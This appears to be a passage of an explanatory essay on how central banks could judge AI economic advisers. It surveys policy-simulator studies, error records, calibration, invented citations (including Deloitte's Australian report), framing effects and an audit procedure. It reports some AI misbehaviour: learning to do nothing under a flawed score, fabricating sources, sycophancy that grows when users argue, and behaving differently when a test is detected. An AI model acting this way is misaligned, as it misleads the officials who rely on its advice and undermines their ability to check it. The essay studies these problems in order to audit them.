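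Language models are trained on text about the Lucas critique, and a good one will mention it when asked about a policy like this. That helps, but a model that can point out that expectations may change can't necessarily predict how far or how fast they will.

### Choosing policy in a simulated economy

Some researchers let AI systems set policy in simulated economies. Unlike a central bank, a simulator can run the same year twice, with and without a rate cut.

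*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a small language model to six simulators built on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In these models, households and firms plan ahead and the economy is subject to random shocks. Economists developed them partly in answer to Lucas, by deriving behaviour from people's goals and expectations instead of from past patterns alone. At each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy and a summary of how economic discussion has shifted. It chooses a policy action, such as a change in the interest rate, and the simulator calculates the state of the economy in the next quarter. The language model's reward depends on how close inflation, output and sometimes unemployment come to their targets.

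The paper describes this design but reports no results for the language model. The cells of its main comparison are still marked "TBD", so it offers no evidence yet about whether AI can choose policy well.

In its preliminary checks, before involving the language model, the researchers picked some actions by hand and calculated a loss, where a higher number means a larger miss. In a simulated recession, a small interest-rate cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Taken literally, this would mean cutting rates in a recession does harm. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the score covered too short a period, so it included the downsides of acting but missed later benefits. An AI trained on that score could learn to do nothing and still look successful.

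The score also depended on the weights. When the economy had both high inflation and weak output, a very small rate rise improved the score under weights that emphasised inflation, while a larger rise worsened it under the standard weights. The rises also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Still, an AI trained on such a score will pursue whatever priorities the score's weights set.

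### Taxes and pensions in a simulator

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports policy results from a simulated US economy, built in two stages. The researchers first trained a neural network on survey data for 2014–2018 to model how households spend and work. They then placed these simulated households in an economy with firms, a bank and a government, and adjusted the economy's settings until it reproduced national statistics for 2015–2019.

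The simulated economy resembles the real one in some respects. Its predicted distribution of household spending for 2020–2024 overlapped with the observed distribution by 94.9%. Its one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and capital. Errors that small are not very impressive, because US output usually changes by only two or three percent a year, so last year's level is already a close guess. In longer forecasts, its errors on annual output growth were about the same as those of a much older economic model by Mark Gertler. It also missed the fall in output in 2020, as human forecasters often miss recessions, but it produced a recession and then a rebound when the researchers imposed a cut in working hours.

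A language model from DeepSeek then set tax or pension policy in this economy, either directly or by proposing several policies, trying them in the simulator and picking one. When its goal was to raise GDP through taxes, testing policies first led it to choose lower and less progressive income taxes. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.89% higher than under its direct decisions, or 10.29% higher in a version with an epidemic. With pensions, where it chose later retirement, the gains were 2.05% and 2.69%.

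These gains don't show that the chosen taxes would be good for the United States. The AI consulted the simulator before it chose, and the researchers then judged its choice in the same simulator, so its results could improve even if the simulator was wrong about the economy. The researchers also measured the gains against the same AI's direct decisions, which may have been poor.

The size of the gain depends on how people respond to taxes. In the version without an epidemic, total hours worked were 13.29% higher by 2025, equivalent to a 40-hour week becoming about 45 hours. The simulator predicts hours worked less well than any other part of household behaviour. Its error on changes in individual hours was 0.94, where predicting the average change for every household would score 1. About 24% of the survey records showed no hours worked, but the network predicted zero hours for only 7%. The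 simulated households also learned by imitating people who lived under the tax policies of 2014–2018, so the Lucas critique applies whenever the AI tries a new policy.

The AI gave very different advice when its goal changed. When Mi and colleagues told it to maximise social welfare instead of GDP, it chose higher and more progressive income taxes. Compared with its direct decisions, welfare in the final year rose by 34.40% and GDP fell by 11.11%. When the goal was a larger pension fund, it raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%, and the fund was 87% larger while GDP was 2.47% lower. Officials can use a simulator to see such trade-offs, but the welfare figure depends on the researchers' formula for wellbeing.

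### When simulators disagree

Different simulators can predict opposite effects from the same policy. Mi and colleagues tested a burst of early government borrowing in their own simulator and in Gertler's model. Both predicted that consumption would rise and total investment would fall in the short run. But Gertler's model predicted a 0.489% fall in output, because firms would have less capital, while the new simulator predicted a 0.098% rise. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish which prediction is correct, since no real economy took both paths.

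An AI adviser that relied on the new simulator would predict that early borrowing slightly raises output, while one that relied on Gertler's would predict a loss, though both would be reasoning correctly from their models. A bank could guard against this by testing a proposed rate cut in several simulators and looking at the worst result, as Dubey and colleagues plan to do. If the cut helps in all of them, the bank has more reason to make it, unless the simulators are all built on the same mistaken assumption about how people will respond.

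## What a record of errors says about the next answer

A central bank that consults an AI will eventually find a mistake in its work, perhaps in a forecast or a footnote. The bank then has to decide how much to trust the AI's next answer, which may be on a different subject.

People often forget such a mistake when the subject changes. The novelist Michael Crichton named this habit Gell-Mann amnesia after discussing it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Sumner brought it up in an Econlib post, where he judged o1's essay on inflation to be modestly below the standard of the New York Times. He still ended the post by saying that AI systems already impressed him greatly outside his own field.

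Errors in the answers you can check are evidence about the answers you can't, so it is a mistake to disregard them when you move to another subject. This evidence may be stronger for a language model than for a newspaper, because a reporter who gets a physics story wrong probably didn't write the foreign news, whereas a single model answers on every subject. But the model's training data may cover one subject well and another badly, so errors about monetary policy may still be weak evidence of its accuracy on trade law.

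### When the inference fails

A record of errors is a reliable guide to an AI's next answer if the checked answers are a fair sample of the answers it gives. It is unreliable if someone chose the questions to trip the AI, or if the answers came from another version of the model. Sumner's oil-price question had both problems, since he was trying to stump the AI and used a smaller model than the one Cowen had praised. A trick question can expose a real weakness, but it can't show how often that weakness matters. Impressive answers that people share online are also unrepresentative, because few people share the dull ones.

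Specialists may also mark an answer wrong because they hold a minority view, as Cowen thought Sumner had done over interest on bank reserves.

### Updating on an audit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official's trust in an AI is worth 8 right answers in 10. She expects it to be right 80% of the time, and she holds this view about as firmly as if she had checked ten of its answers. She then audits 20 more answers and finds 14 right. To update, she adds the two records together:

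(8 + 14) ÷ (10 + 20) = 22 ÷ 30 ≈ 73%

The result is closer to the audit's 70% than to her original 80% because the audit contains twice as many answers as her original trust counted as. If her trust had counted as 80 right answers in 100, the same audit would have lowered it only to 94 in 120, or 78%. Thirty answers in total are too few for a precise estimate, and the AI's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 80s.

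If the audited answers were about banking regulation and she wants advice on interest rates, she can give each one less than full weight. Counting each as half an answer gives 15 right in 20, or 75%. The choice of one half is a judgment, but it is better than ignoring the audit or treating it as fully relevant.

### Why one average misleads

An AI can do well in a fair audit and still be a poor guide in a dispute. Suppose it is right on 90% of settled questions and 50% of contested ones, on which leading economists are divided or uncertain. If three quarters of the test is settled, its score is:

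0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

Policymakers rarely need advice on questions that economists have already settled. If nine in ten of the questions policymakers dispute are also contested among economists, the AI will be right on 54% of all the questions policymakers dispute. On a contested yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular rate cut would lower unemployment by at least 0.2 percentage points, an official who trusts the 80% score is relying on an answer no better than a coin toss.

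Lee and colleagues found a smaller gap of this kind in their study of ideological bias. Closed models correctly predicted the direction of an effect for 60.8% of the findings on which supporters of intervention and of free markets would expect different results, and for 74.5% of the rest. The disputed findings made up only a tenth of the benchmark, so an overall average would be about 73%, which would hide most of the drop. Even on the disputed findings, the models did much better than random guessing, which would be right about 25% of the time because each question had four possible answers.

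Economists probably do worse on contested questions too, so the AI's low score on them isn't enough reason to prefer economists. The bank needs separate scores for both advisers on contested questions.

### When the less accurate adviser is more useful

An accuracy score also ignores how confident an adviser was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, takes this into account. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of

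(confidence − result)²

where confidence is the probability the adviser gives to its own answer, and the result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An adviser who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Someone who always claims 50% confidence scores 0.25.

Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions about whether a proposed policy change would work.

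| | Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Adviser B, when sure | 96% | 50 | 48 |
| Adviser B, when unsure | 56% | 50 | 28 |

Adviser A is right 80 times and adviser B 76 times. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B has the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.14 compared with A's 0.16. A is equally confident in every answer, so the bank can't use that confidence to tell A's good answers from its bad ones.

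Suppose the bank gains one point for a successful change, loses five for a harmful one, and scores zero for doing nothing. If A endorses all 100 changes and the bank makes them all, it gains 80 points and loses 100. If B also endorses all 100 but the bank acts only when B is sure, it gains 48 points and loses 10.

B's confidence is useful only because it is reliable, whereas most of the models that Gürdal and Torul tested were overconfident.

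### Invented sources

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Citing a source that doesn't exist is one of the easiest errors to detect, but consultants and officials still miss it.

In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes citations to other works that didn't exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund its last payment, but said that correcting the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

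Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter that its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, which ran on two older OpenAI models, at the end of the project. They gave the AI their full list of sources and draft citations to complete and format, and had it shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

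If Deloitte's account is right, the invented sources came from a formatting step and are weak evidence about the quality of the analysis. But the team had also used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the department's consent, to analyse the system's computer code, and readers couldn't tell from the footnotes which parts someone had checked. Fortune (2025) reported similar problems in another Deloitte report, for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

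Newer systems still invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten AI systems cited. It counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive had no record of it. By this measure, the systems had invented 3% to 13% of the addresses. The two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, did worse on average than ordinary models with web search. But one invented 3.5% and the other 13.3%, so a system's type is a poor guide to its reliability.

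If an AI invents 5% of the web addresses it cites, and the errors are independent, a report with 50 addresses has about a 92% chance of containing at least one invented address. A reader who finds one therefore learns very little about the AI that wrote the report. The bank should work out what share of the sources are invented and compare it with the share for other advisers.

Error rates can be much higher when models produce academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

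Many of these references get past human authors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references and measured how much the share that couldn't be matched to a real work had risen since before language models came into use. From that rise, it estimated that by August 2025 AI had invented 1.91% of references on SSRN, a repository for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, and 0.39% on arXiv, which mostly covers mathematics, physics and computing. In biomedicine, a Lancet study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found a fabricated reference in one in 277 papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

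Software can catch most invented web addresses. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links in the models' answers fell below 1%. The tool can't check whether a working page supports the claim it is cited for, so someone still has to read the page.

### Faulty reasoning

An AI can also cite real sources but reason badly from them. This should worry a bank more than an invented footnote, because the same weakness could affect advice on any subject.

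In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, such as how a monopolist should set its price, each with one correct answer. The models got 58.7% right on average, and the best got 83.4%. Akimitsu then added to each problem a short passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

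The models showed none of the usual signs of trouble. They still explained their answers, and the answers still followed from the stated reasoning. On average, they rated the problems as easier with the distracting passage than without it. Accuracy fell about as much in models that reason at length by default as in models that can't. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not protect the models from the distraction.

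Repeating a question wouldn't reliably expose the error either, because models without a reasoning mode tended to give the same wrong answer each time. Answers from reasoning models varied more.

Akimitsu's problems didn't cover macroeconomics, and no economists took the test, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. An AI model graded the answers, though a second model agreed with 97.6% of the grades it checked. The result still matters for a bank because a briefing on interest rates contains dozens of statistics, many of them irrelevant. A bank could test its own AI by adding a paragraph to a briefing, for example on last year's tourism figures, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

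### Misjudged reactions

Economically sound advice can still fail if people don't react as the adviser expected. Oren Cass, chief economist at American Compass, a conservative think tank, described an AI-written tariff plan that someone had emailed him when o1 was new. The plan was to adjust tariffs on Chinese goods for shipping costs, on the theory that Chinese citizens and businesses might then see the tariffs as more legitimate and resent them less. Cass thought this absurd, because people hurt by a tariff will not mind it less if its formula is fair. He complained of an "imitation of technical rigor lacking any grasp of real-world political economy".

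Cass is probably right, but this is one anecdote about an early model. Nobody tried the plan, and the AI wrote only that people "might" react this way. A better test would record an AI's predictions of how governments will respond to newly announced tariffs and score them once the governments have acted.

ChatGPT has also misjudged a much smaller group, the board of a central bank. In *Loquacity and Visible Emotion*, Biancotti and Camassa (2023), two Bank of Italy employees, asked it what style would suit the Bank's board and then had it write the board a policy brief. With web browsing on, ChatGPT recommended loquacity and visible emotion, apparently because it had relied on the website of a British firm that sells cultural training. With browsing off, it sensibly recommended a clear and formal style.

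The brief covered the benefits and risks of using ChatGPT in economics and finance. ChatGPT produced a good outline within seconds, but Biancotti and Camassa found the full text superficial. The text described GPT-3 as the latest model, although they were using GPT-4. It also described ChatGPT as able to analyse markets in real time, which that version could not do, and omitted the risk that ChatGPT would make things up. It hardly mentioned cross-border issues, which they had asked for, and left out the rivalry between states over AI.

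The experiment used a single model that is now long out of date, so its results can't be used to estimate current error rates. They are still useful as a list of mistakes to look for, especially omissions. A board member could look up which model was the latest, but might never notice that a whole subject was missing.

### Answers that change with the wording or the user

Biancotti and Camassa also asked ChatGPT why it was a good thing that language models learn to represent human language faithfully, then replaced "good" with "bad". ChatGPT listed benefits in the first case and dangers in the second. The two answers are compatible, but an official who asked only one of the questions would have received a one-sided briefing.

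Newer models still react to wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that all seven models it tested changed their advice when the same odds were worded as losses instead of gains. The change was larger than the variation from asking the same question repeatedly. For example, an AI might give different advice if an official says a policy has a 30% chance of failing to save jobs rather than a 70% chance of saving them.

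An AI's consistent answers to a repeated question can give false reassurance. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), asking AI models for financial advice twice with the same prompt moved the recommended share of stocks by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Changing a household's answer to one question about its risk tolerance moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. Claude Sonnet 5.5's recommendation moved least. Some change is right, because a cautious household should own fewer stocks. But households don't always give the same answer when asked again, so the advice depended heavily on an unreliable input. A central bank also relies on uncertain inputs, such as its estimate of the neutral interest rate, and could check how much the AI's advice changes across the plausible range.

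An AI may also change its answer to please the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 84.7% of the 249 experts surveyed correctly predicted that a chatbot like ChatGPT would be sycophantic. How much sycophancy an audit finds depends on how the auditors question the AI. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models on 38 topics, including gun access and the death penalty. Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34.2% of the topics when users asked for its opinion, and on 94.7% when they argued with it. Nearly every other model also became much more sycophantic when users argued, so a bank that tests an AI only with neutral questions may badly underestimate how sycophantic it will be in a meeting.

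Auditors can test an AI by varying who seems to be asking, as *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) does. In its prompts, a user presented as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate in economics claims that a universal basic income would greatly reduce poverty. An AI that assesses the evidence should give all three users the same answer.

### Old records and new versions

When a developer replaces a model, the bank's record of the old one loses some of its value, and the new version may be no better. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models for a common programming error, recommending software packages that don't exist. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist. The best model from an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% in 2024.

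The old version's record still has some value, because successive models from the same company often share training data and methods. Suppose the old version got 80 of 100 questions right, and the bank counts each of those answers as a fifth of an answer from the new one. The new version then starts with 16 right in 20. If it gets 14 of its own first 20 right, the combined estimate is 30 in 40, or 75%. The choice of a fifth matters less as the new version answers more questions.

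A model's behaviour can also change with its prompts and setting, as Brunnermeier notes, so the bank should test the whole system it plans to use. A model that can detect a test may behave differently in ordinary use, which is a reason to keep scoring its advice after the audit.

### Whether to judge economists by the same rules

Economists' mistakes should count against them just as an AI's do. If a bad inflation forecast lowers a central bank's trust in an AI, the 2021 forecasts that called inflation transitory should lower its trust in the people who made them. The AI and the economists should answer the same questions with the same information and be scored by the same formula. An economist who signs a report containing references invented by an AI should also be marked down for them.

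An economist's forecasts from ten years ago are still some evidence about her judgment today, because she is the same person. A bank may have only a few months of answers from an AI before a new version replaces it, but the bank can add to that record quickly by asking the AI hundreds of questions in a day, far more than an economist would answer.

Economists also have reputations to lose, but any care this encourages will already show in their records, so the bank should not give them extra credit for it. Deloitte's reputation did not prevent the errors in the Australian report. After the errors came to light, its chief executive apologised to the department by letter and accepted responsibility for the firm's failure to follow its own review procedures (Deloitte, 2025).

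The biggest difference between an AI and human experts is how far one mistake can spread. Suppose ten central banks each consult a different adviser, and each adviser has a 10% chance of misjudging a recession. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the banks all use the same AI, with the same 10% chance of error, and it gives them the same answer, the chance is one in ten. The average number of mistaken banks is one in both cases, but ten simultaneous mistakes would do far more damage to the world economy.

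Using different models helps only partly, since the four models in Zhao and colleagues' nowcasting contest shared an error on headline inflation. Running the same model twice helps even less, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) acknowledges when it reports that two runs of Claude Opus 4.8 derived the same mathematical result. One advantage of a shared model is that a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for every user at once.

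### How to audit an adviser

A central bank could audit an AI or an economist in the following way, leaving out the steps that make sense only for software.

1. List the kinds of question the bank needs answered, and choose test questions by a fixed rule, such as every forecast the bank needed last quarter. Don't pick questions because they seem likely to trip the adviser.
2. Label each question as settled or contested before seeing any answers. Include at least 50 contested ones if possible, since even then a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.
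3. Test the exact version and software that the bank will use, on questions whose answers are not yet public.
4. Ask for a probability with each answer. Put the same questions to the bank's current advisers, then compare Brier scores separately for settled and contested questions.
5. Ask some questions again with the odds reworded, an irrelevant paragraph added, or a user who argues for the opposite conclusion. Count how often the advice changes.
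6. Check that every cited source exists, and read a sample to see whether they support the claims.
7. Sort the errors by type and note whether they lean in one direction, such as forecasting inflation too low.
8. Add the results to the earlier record, keep scoring the adviser's real advice, and repeat the audit whenever the model changes.
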